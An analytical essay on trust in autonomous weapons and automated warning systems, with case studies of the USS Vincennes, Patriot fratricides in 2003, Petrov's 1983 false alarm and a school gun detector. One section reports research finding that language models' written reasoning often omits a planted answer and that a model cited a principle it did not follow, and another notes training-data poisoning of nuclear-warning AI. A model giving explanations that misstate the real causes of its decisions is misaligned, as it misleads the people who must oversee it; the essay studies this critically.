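Wood argues that handlers need familiarity with a system more than transparency. Dog owners often trust their own dogs more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why dogs behave as they do. The handler would therefore start working with the system during its training, learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide whether releasing the system was safe and lawful, and would bear responsibility for what it did. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians trace any failure and have some say in retraining.

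A handler who had spent weeks trying to fool the patrol's drone might well have tested it by waving a broom at it. Even without that test, the handler would probably have learned that the drone does badly in new surroundings, and would keep it out of the flooded street. That knowledge would be valuable, but it falls short of the trust that the patrol has in a comrade, because the handler still doesn't know what the drone would do once it stops being predictable.

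Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity may increase trust without improving prediction, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Handlers whose trust grows faster than their ability to predict the weapon are likely to overtrust it. They may also become too attached. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot that was meant to keep people out of danger. One suggestion is to pair the handler with the software and load it into whichever drone is available, so that the handler keeps the same partner if a drone is lost.

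The comparison with dogs fails in other ways, several of which Wood acknowledges. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, but networked weapons can all make the same mistake at once. Bad training data or enemy jamming can also cause errors unlike a nervous animal's. A dog changes little from week to week, but a software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight, so that the handler's feel for the old version no longer applies. A say in retraining wouldn't solve this unless the handler also had time to get to know the new version. Wood presents no experiment with handlers and says that only thorough empirical research can settle how explanations affect them.

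### Is a good record enough?

Perhaps soldiers don't need to know why an autonomous weapon acts as it does if it is right often enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

For a weapon, though, a good record in testing may not carry over to combat. Let s be the share of situations that differ from those in testing. If a system is right with probability f in familiar situations and u in unfamiliar ones, its overall accuracy is

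p = (1 − s)f + su.

Suppose an autonomous weapon is right 99.9% of the time in familiar situations and 70% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If 1% of situations are unfamiliar, it is right 99.6% of the time overall. If 40% are unfamiliar, it is right only about 88% of the time, although the system itself hasn't changed. An enemy will try to create more unfamiliar situations and make the system less accurate in them. Testers find accuracy in unfamiliar situations hardest to measure, because they have to estimate it for situations they haven't thought of. With a comrade, soldiers can get a rough idea of how often that person will be right in unfamiliar situations by understanding the person's reasons.

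A good record can be enough for soldiers to trust an autonomous weapon when the conditions of use match those it was tested in and someone can tell when they stop matching. Danks told Increment that developers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but that the systems are not necessarily good at recognising which context they are in. A handler or commander, who may be far away, would have to do that.

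Wood's earlier article, *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, argues that unreliability restricts how, when and where such weapons may be used, but does not justify rejecting all of them. The problem of reasons also limits their use without ruling them out entirely. A weapon that hunts submarines in a closed patch of ocean will encounter fewer unexpected situations than one flying over a town.

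Roff and Danks also compare the weapon with a rather good comrade. Real soldiers panic, take revenge and misread people, and their friends are often the last to expect it, so thick trust can also be overtrust. A drone whose value of u is unknown might still do better in the flooded street than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, but the patrol has no way of finding out beforehand.

### Do today's explanations supply reasons?

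Language models can explain decisions in fluent prose, which AI systems could not do when Roff and Danks wrote. A drone equipped with a language model could tell the patrol that it held fire because the man was carrying a broom. That sounds much like a comrade's reason, but it is one only if the broom affected the drone's decision.

The reason a model states for an answer often differs from the real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers slipped an answer into a question and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models often gave the same answer after researchers cut their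 written reasoning short or put errors into it. It raises a similar doubt about newer tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are trained to produce text from which the activity can be reconstructed, and text can meet that requirement without explaining anything. The role that written reasoning plays in producing an answer varies, however, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links it to the difficulty of the task.

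An explanation can be incomplete and still help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. This is close to a measurable version of thick trust. They had 18 models make and explain decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score was the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

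(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 9/30, or 0.3. The actual scores ranged from 0.11 to about 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same decision, even stronger models. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some self-knowledge.

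But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

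Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people, too, were better at predicting GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions when they saw its explanations. In a parallel test with AI judges, the benefit varied with how the researchers had altered the questions. Justifications written after the answer helped those judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning did, so an explanation can be useful without being a transcript of the model's thinking.

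Explanations from present-day models are therefore more than plausible text, but they tell a soldier much less than a comrade's reasons would. The cases in Mayne and colleagues' test differed from the originals in at most two details, such as a patient's age. A flooded street differs from a dry village in many more ways, and no one in these studies was trying to deceive the model. Misleading explanations may also read as well as accurate ones, so a soldier can't easily pick them out. If a strike requires 99.9% certainty, an explanation might give a good reason to hold fire or look again, but it couldn't justify the strike by itself. Wood adds that explanations might create a false sense of security and dull a handler's instincts.

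### Limiting how much trust the weapon needs

Another approach is to reduce how much trust soldiers need. McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, observes that developers usually talk about making AI trustworthy, while legal discussions of autonomous weapons are about controlling it. Trusting a system means accepting some uncertainty about what it will do, which control aims to limit. Research on organisations contains two views of how trust and control are related. In the first, they are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee less supervises more. In the second, they can reinforce each other.

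McFarland proposes that law should limit what a system may do, but interfere no more than necessary in how it stays within those limits. Designers should then ensure that operators never have to trust the system beyond them. The patrol's commander might confine the drone to one street for ten minutes and allow it to attack only vehicles. The patrol would still have to trust the drone to recognise vehicles, but would no longer have to trust it to judge people with brooms.

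This looks like the most practical answer to Roff and Danks, because it makes the drone more like the rifle, which can fail in only a few ways. It works only if the limits keep the drone from making the judgements it makes badly. A boundary around the flooded street would not protect the residents inside it if the drone could still attack people. The limits also have to hold after launch. Danks warned Increment that an enemy will try to use any off switch that the weapon's owner can use, so he wanted a human to assess both the system and its surroundings before deciding whether to launch. If the weapon loiters for hours, those surroundings may change after the decision.

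Tight limits also have a military drawback. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They would prefer people to command machines the way many Western armies say they command soldiers, by setting the purpose and the acceptable risk and letting subordinates choose the method. But they describe trust between a commander and a subordinate as mutual, and judge that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts. Moving from control to command would bring back the need for trust that McFarland's limits were supposed to contain.

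### Whose purposes does talk of trust serve?

All of these proposals assume that the problem is how to make trust in the weapon appropriate. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of American, British and Australian defence documents, objects to that assumption. It argues that the language of trust helps armed forces develop and adopt these systems, and draws attention away from whom they will use them against and why.

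Some of the documents support this. A US strategy presents trust as valuable because it "enables rapid adoption and operationalization of new technology". Britain's defence AI strategy says an immediate challenge is to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust do not "impede" legitimate development. The Australian navy states that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as if trust were a feature it could specify in advance. The study also finds that the documents repeatedly contrast democracies that care about trustworthy AI with adversaries that don't.

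Defenders of the concept can reply that trust, properly understood, also gives reasons to refuse a weapon. Roff and Danks used the concept to argue that soldiers could not yet trust autonomous weapons, and Konaev and colleagues list "uncritical and excessive trust" among the risks. The same study notes that US documents discuss trust that is "appropriate" to what a system can do. It also acknowledges that it has not shown how the language of trust affects military decisions or how audiences receive it. Officials who wanted these weapons for other reasons might have bought them without mentioning trust.

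This reply defends the concept against the charge that it can only promote adoption, but it doesn't answer the question about purpose. If the drone could tell fighters from residents perfectly, the patrol would have good reason to trust it, but that wouldn't settle whether the patrol should be in that town at all. Balis and O'Neill include the purpose of using AI among their trust points, which allows this question to be raised, but only for the people giving the orders.

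## Two air-defence disasters: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot missiles in 2003

For decades air-defence crews have had to decide, often within a minute, whether to believe what a computer shows them about an approaching aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, had accurate data about an airliner but believed something else, and killed 290 people. In 2003 American crews of the Patriot missile system believed computers that were wrong, and killed three airmen from their own side. Neither Patriot nor Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, was AI in today's sense, because both followed rules that engineers had written in advance and did not learn from data. But their crews, like people who use newer software, had to choose between acting on what the screen showed and spending scarce time checking it.

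### What the *Vincennes* crew had and what they believed

Aegis combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and can guide missiles towards them. On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iranian fighters also used that airport. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing everyone aboard.

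The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony:

| | What the tapes recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
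| Identification signal | Mode III only, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, with a code the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual airliner track and moving to attack |

The mistaken F-14 label came from a stray signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends out a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. One operator selected the airliner on his console, but the range setting for his queries did not move with it. For almost 90 seconds he kept querying the area around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large display. Aegis's main computers never recorded a Mode II signal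 from Flight 655.

The supposed descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who kept reporting it had a console showing a steady climb. Fogarty thought he might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. A Navy medical team suggested that stress had made him fit the data to an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Three others supported his report, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The large displays could not show altitude, but the captain's air-warfare adviser could have read it on the console in front of him. He passed the report on unchecked, and said of his colleagues that he "had no reason to doubt them".

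The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

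### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

According to the official investigation, Aegis correctly tracked the aircraft's altitude, speed and course as it climbed, but did not identify it as civilian. Its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one by radar, and the Mode III code was inconclusive because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode and sometimes flew along commercial routes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. A crew member had entered the track as "unknown-assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast. These findings contradict a common account in which Aegis was right and the crew ignored it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a version of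 that account, stating that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft ascending from launch.

The data were therefore good evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but somebody still had to interpret them. On the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, crew members judged from similar readings that it was a commercial flight. Their captain also decided it was not a threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship.

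Senior officers disagreed about whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his ship's computers, which is probably as much as the evidence supports. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked, and that Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile. Crowe had initially told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted those claims with Fogarty's findings. If Crowe's later argument is right, the rule that an unidentified aircraft counted as an enemy contributed more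 to the loss of Flight 655 than any distrust of Aegis.

Algorithm aversion also describes this case poorly, because the crew did not weigh the computer's data and reject them. The air-warfare adviser told investigators that data meant nothing to him at that moment because he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He trusted his comrades, as soldiers do, but here he trusted them too much. The crew also relied too readily on a machine when they accepted the stray Mode II signal, so the case is only roughly the opposite of Patriot.

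Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy's leaders had feared for Aegis's reputation until leaks from the investigation put the blame on the crew. But weaknesses in the equipment had made the crew's mistakes easier to make. Fogarty recommended that nobody be punished, and asked the Navy to consider correcting two of these weaknesses by showing altitude on the large displays and making IFF queries follow the selected aircraft.

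### How Patriot came to have so much trust

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He argues that the mode suited Safeguard, but that Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where misidentification is much more likely. In its first guidance, the Army told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode.

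That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with Patriot that it grew complacent. But the news agency UPI (2003) reported that the Pentagon first claimed hits on 41 of 42 targeted Scuds and later reduced its estimate to 70% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. Congress's auditors put the figure closer to 9%.

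Exercises had also exposed the danger to friendly aircraft. In a 1988 exercise with jammed radios and IFF, Patriot batteries "fired" on half of the friendly aircraft that strayed into their zones. With IFF working, the figure was still 6%. In another simulation, waiting 60 seconds before firing cut such mistakes by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through, but a crew cannot wait that long when a ballistic missile is falling towards it.

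In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it. The review found that operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying targets. The Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught operators about it, and it encouraged them to fire early and trust the system "without question".

### The Tornado

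Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

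The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew got no cockpit warning. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the attack. The battery could not query the aircraft in Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means working without full links to headquarters, not firing automatically.

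According to the British summary, the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the event. The inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But the crew thought a missile was about to hit them, and their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

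Overtrust therefore explains only part of the loss. The crew used the one check they had, but the aircraft's faulty equipment produced a wrong result. They overtrusted the system when they treated the lack of a reply as confirmation of the computer's earlier suggestion.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave commanders a chance to review each shot before it was fired.

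On 2 April 2003 the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. When a launcher came ready, the system fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and died six seconds later.

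The official summary differs from Hawley's account, in which nobody quite chose to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch. Hawley, who had studied the inquiry reports for the Army, offers a mechanism, but he was writing more than a decade later. The summary did not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

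Central Command also found that the operators grew more confident because their reports agreed. Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources err independently. Two batteries that each raise a false alarm one time in ten will do so together only one time in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but perhaps close to one time in ten if the same interference or design flaw misleads both. The supporting reports aboard the *Vincennes* that the aircraft was descending were not independent either.

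The standby order shows that a safeguard can fail even when a person controls the final step. This safeguard relied on that person knowing that "ready" meant "fire".

### What 11 engagements can establish

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so Hawley gives a fratricide rate of 18%. With so few cases, the underlying rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%, but it assumes that the engagements were independent and equally risky. Neither assumption holds, because the rules changed after the Tornado was shot down and each loss had its own causes.

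Eleven engagements can still rule out a very safe system. If only one shot in a thousand hit a friendly aircraft, the chance of two or more such hits in 11 shots would be about one in 18,000. The sample is too small to give a good estimate of how dangerous Patriot was, but it is hard to reconcile with the unquestioning trust that the Army had taught.

The 18% is also a share of shots, while a pilot would want to know the risk per flight, which was tiny because more than 1,000 aircraft flew over Iraq each day. Someone deciding whether to let Patriot fire does need the share of shots, and for aircraft alone it was far worse than 18%, because both aircraft that Patriot hit were friendly. Central Command told UPI that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war.

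### Why a person at the console may add little

Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of the shots it recommends, and the crew catches a share d of those errors. The share of recommended shots that hit the wrong target is then

e(1 − d).

If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the crew catches nine errors in ten, 0.2% of the shots are mistakes. If the crew approves every shot, 2% are mistakes, the same as with no crew, even though a person presses the button. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target.

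A crew has to know how a system fails to catch its errors. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Drills taught operators to carry out the right steps quickly but did little to prepare them to question what the screen showed. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

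Even a well-trained crew would have found the job hard. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and the longer a system works without trouble, the less they check it. When something does go wrong, they have little time to work out what has been happening before they respond. Hawley adds that operators lose their skills as the machine takes over more of the work, and that the extreme situations where those skills matter most are hard to reproduce in simulators. He says he no longer knows what adequate training for such a role would be.

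That admission makes training look like a weaker remedy than his main conclusion suggests. Better training could have taught the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to be suspicious, but it would not have given them the missing codes, the data link or more time. Hawley also does not want people to approve every shot. He warns that crews who supervise the system too closely could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

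Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so his account is partly about being proved right. But the British inquiry and the Army's board reached similar conclusions about training. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, separately recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing situations.

### Who stopped trusting Patriot

Some aircrew treated Patriot as a danger to themselves. In his last email home, White described flying along airborne highways that keep aircraft apart and "of course steer you clear of the army's Patriot batteries". UPI reports that this was among his main concerns, though one email can't show how common the worry was.

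British commanders tried to restore confidence soon after the Tornado was lost. Group Captain Simon Dobb said that the Americans had changed Patriot's rules of engagement, and "categorically" assured his crews that there was no danger of another mistaken attack. But the US Army operated Patriot, and nobody had had time to test the change. White died 11 days after the Tornado crew.

Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired on and disabled a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. UPI cites a report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues say the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. If so, he was reacting to a threat, and the attack does not show that he had lost trust in Patriot.

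The US Air Force's loss of trust in Patriot had the most serious consequences. The Air Force had operational control of the system, and after White's death it barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. A narrower ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved White, because the system had reported his F/A-18 as a missile. Such a ban might still look better calibrated, given that Patriot had destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. The wider ban left troops more exposed to real missiles, and they were lucky that Iraq launched no more that Patriot needed to stop.

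### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps its most important change. It added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. It also tested new software and a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post meant to take firing decisions away from two people in a van.

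The improvement was partial. In an operational test in 2006, Hawley's team still saw simulated fratricides, along with the kinds of dropped tracks and lost connections that had led to the real ones. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, yet the request to release the software mostly did not address these problems. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still not substantially longer, that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script. The Air Force also kept control of permission to fire. So 14 years after the shootdowns, the new rules had lasted better than the effort to build expert crews. Building expertise would have taken longer than introducing a rule because the Army would have had to change how it assigns people to jobs.

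### The Army and the Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues use Aegis and Patriot to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures. Both systems let people identify aircraft themselves or leave it to the computer, and both can either recommend a shot or fire unless someone intervenes. But the Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and its training stressed their responsibility and the possibility of faulty equipment.

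The comparison makes it plausible that procedures shape trust, since crews with similar technology had very different habits. It can't show which approach is safer, because a cruiser has many more people to share the work than a Patriot van, the two systems do different jobs, and there are too few accidents to separate the effect of policy from other factors. The Navy manual that the study quotes also dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it may not describe how that crew had trained.

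The manual warns that IFF may be malfunctioning and advises sending aircraft to look at the contact, but if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who doubts the equipment may therefore fire at the same aircraft as a Patriot operator who trusts it completely.

The Army's Fire Coordination Center was a step towards the Navy's approach, and Hawley compares it to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. A larger team has more chances to notice a mistake, but someone still has to act on the warning. In the *Vincennes*'s combat information centre, one officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, that it might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, and fired about three minutes later.

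## Rare threats and false alarms: missile warning and gun detection

Patriot crews faced real missile attacks in 2003, but other warning systems are built to detect events that almost never happen, such as a nuclear attack or a gunman in a school. Most of their alarms will be false even if the equipment is excellent, so a user who knows only that the system is accurate will believe its alarms far too readily.

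### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

The cause is the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is among all the cases examined. Suppose a system makes a million checks and only one of them involves a real attack. The system detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases. On average, a million checks then produce 0.99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is

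0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The system is right in 99.9% of its checks and wrong in 99.9% of its alarms.

The system deserves much more trust when it gives no alarm. An attack is under way in only about one in 100 million of those checks. Calibrated trust in this system therefore requires two levels of trust, almost complete when it is silent and very low when it sounds an alarm.

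The alarm is still informative, because it multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. If a crisis has already raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to about one in two. So two officers who agree entirely about the equipment can still reach very different conclusions about an alarm, because they disagree about how likely an attack was beforehand.

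Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance justifies acting depends on the reliance threshold, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. That chance is easily enough to justify waking a second officer but nowhere near enough to justify a nuclear launch.

### What a second sensor adds

If a second, equally accurate sensor checks every alarm from the first, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will wrongly confirm about one of the 1,000 false alarms. An alarm from both sensors is then real about half the time, up from one time in a thousand. But requiring both to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%.

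The gain shrinks quickly if the two sensors share a cause of error, as the Patriot batteries that mistook the same jet for a missile may have done:

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also fool the second | False alarms from both, per million checks | Chance that an alarm from both is real |
|---|---|---|
| None, beyond coincidence | 1 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1% | 11 | about 1 in 12 |
| 10% | 101 | about 1 in 100 |
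| All | 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A shared cause behind just one false alarm in a hundred would remove most of the benefit. It would also be hard to detect, because operators would have to see hundreds of false alarms to tell the first row from the second. This is a good reason to buy a different kind of sensor rather than a second copy of the same one, although even very different sensors may feed the same software.

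### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. His centre had to validate satellite warnings of a nuclear attack before passing them on. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that Soviet ground radars could see warheads only after they rose above the horizon, so leaders might have 15 minutes to respond. The satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30 minutes by detecting the launches themselves. The Soviet Union had brought them into its command system only that year.

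The system reported five missile launches from the United States, one after another, but there were no missiles. Forden and colleagues think sunlight was the probable cause. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the stray light. But it was close to the autumn equinox, and the satellite, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had lined up. High clouds over the base, above much of the absorbing air, could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would have looked like hot missile exhaust.

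They call this a guess based on their own analysis. It fits a change the Soviet Union apparently made the following year, when it began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. It then always saw the missile fields from two very different angles, so the same glare could not affect both views.

The five reports together were little stronger evidence than the first one alone, though they may have looked like mounting evidence. They all came from one satellite, and if the sunlight explanation is right, they were all caused by sunlight reflecting off different clouds.

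Petrov did not believe the warnings, mainly because he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, and five missiles were too few. If only one real attack in a hundred would start so small, while a false alarm could easily show five missiles, the low number reduced the odds of a real attack by a factor of roughly a hundred. His reasoning was good, but he was also lucky. The same reasoning would have misled him if the fault had shown 500 launches, or if the Americans had planned a small first strike.

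Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives two further reasons: Petrov doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. But radar would have detected real missiles only minutes after the satellites did, so at first Petrov would have seen nothing on radar whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar detections became informative only as time passed, and a Soviet leader who waited for that evidence would have given up much of the extra time that the satellites were built to provide.

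The evidence doesn't show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. Forden and colleagues consider it unclear who could have authorised a launch at the time, and under what arrangements. Petrov later described General Staff officers calling him for more information, so the warnings may also have gone to them automatically. If so, other people saw the alarm and could have doubted it too. Petrov seems to have been under pressure to act, and did not, but nobody can say what would have happened if he had reported the alarm as a real attack.

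Much of what is known about his reasoning also comes from his later accounts. Officials investigated his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for hardware that the Soviet Union had rushed into service. He may have remembered his doubts as stronger than they were that night. None of this makes the story false, and his distrust of a new and poorly tested system was better calibrated than his superiors' trust in it.

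### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another that had an early-warning system, but operators can still learn about false alarms because ordinary conditions in the sky cause them. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the Russians had more than 15 years of experience with early-warning satellites and an "enviable database of natural phenomena". Such experience can reduce the false-alarm rate.

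A record with no attacks can't be used to measure how well the system would detect a real one. Test launches and simulations give some idea, but nobody in them is seriously trying to hide missiles or blind the sensors. The base rate is even harder to estimate. The same record fits a risk of one attack per million checks as well as one per billion, but how likely an alarm is to be real depends on which is closer.

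Unlike the satellite system of 1983, newer AI systems learn from examples. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that AI in nuclear command has little data to train on and few benchmarks to test it against. An adversary could also tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and nobody might notice until a crisis. A model trained on simulated attacks also learns what its designers imagine an attack looks like. Petrov at least knew he was assuming that a war would begin with a barrage, but a model could absorb the same assumption from its training examples without anyone having written it down.

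AI is already used in this field, though its exact role is secret. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". That does not mean AI issues attack warnings. Kimball worries that the speed AI makes possible may leave people too little room to oversee decisions or the plans behind them.

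### One gun detector in two school districts

Guns in schools are much more common than nuclear attacks, but any single camera may never film a gun. Omnilert, an American company, sells software that scans video from a school's existing security cameras for guns. When it detects a possible gun, it sends a picture to a person, who decides whether the threat is real. In 2025 the software missed a gun in Nashville and raised a false alarm in Baltimore County, Maryland.

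On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed one student, wounded at least one other and then killed himself. The district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert, an AI gun detection system, which raised no alarm over his pistol. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) reported the next day that, according to the district, he was too far from the cameras. Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* reports that Omnilert's chief executive told CNN the gun had not been visible.

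Omnilert gave more detail after a student whom the gunman had shot in the arm sued the company. WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting* prints its statement in full. The company says the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera later detected the guns of responding police officers. The company concludes that its system "did not malfunction in any way".

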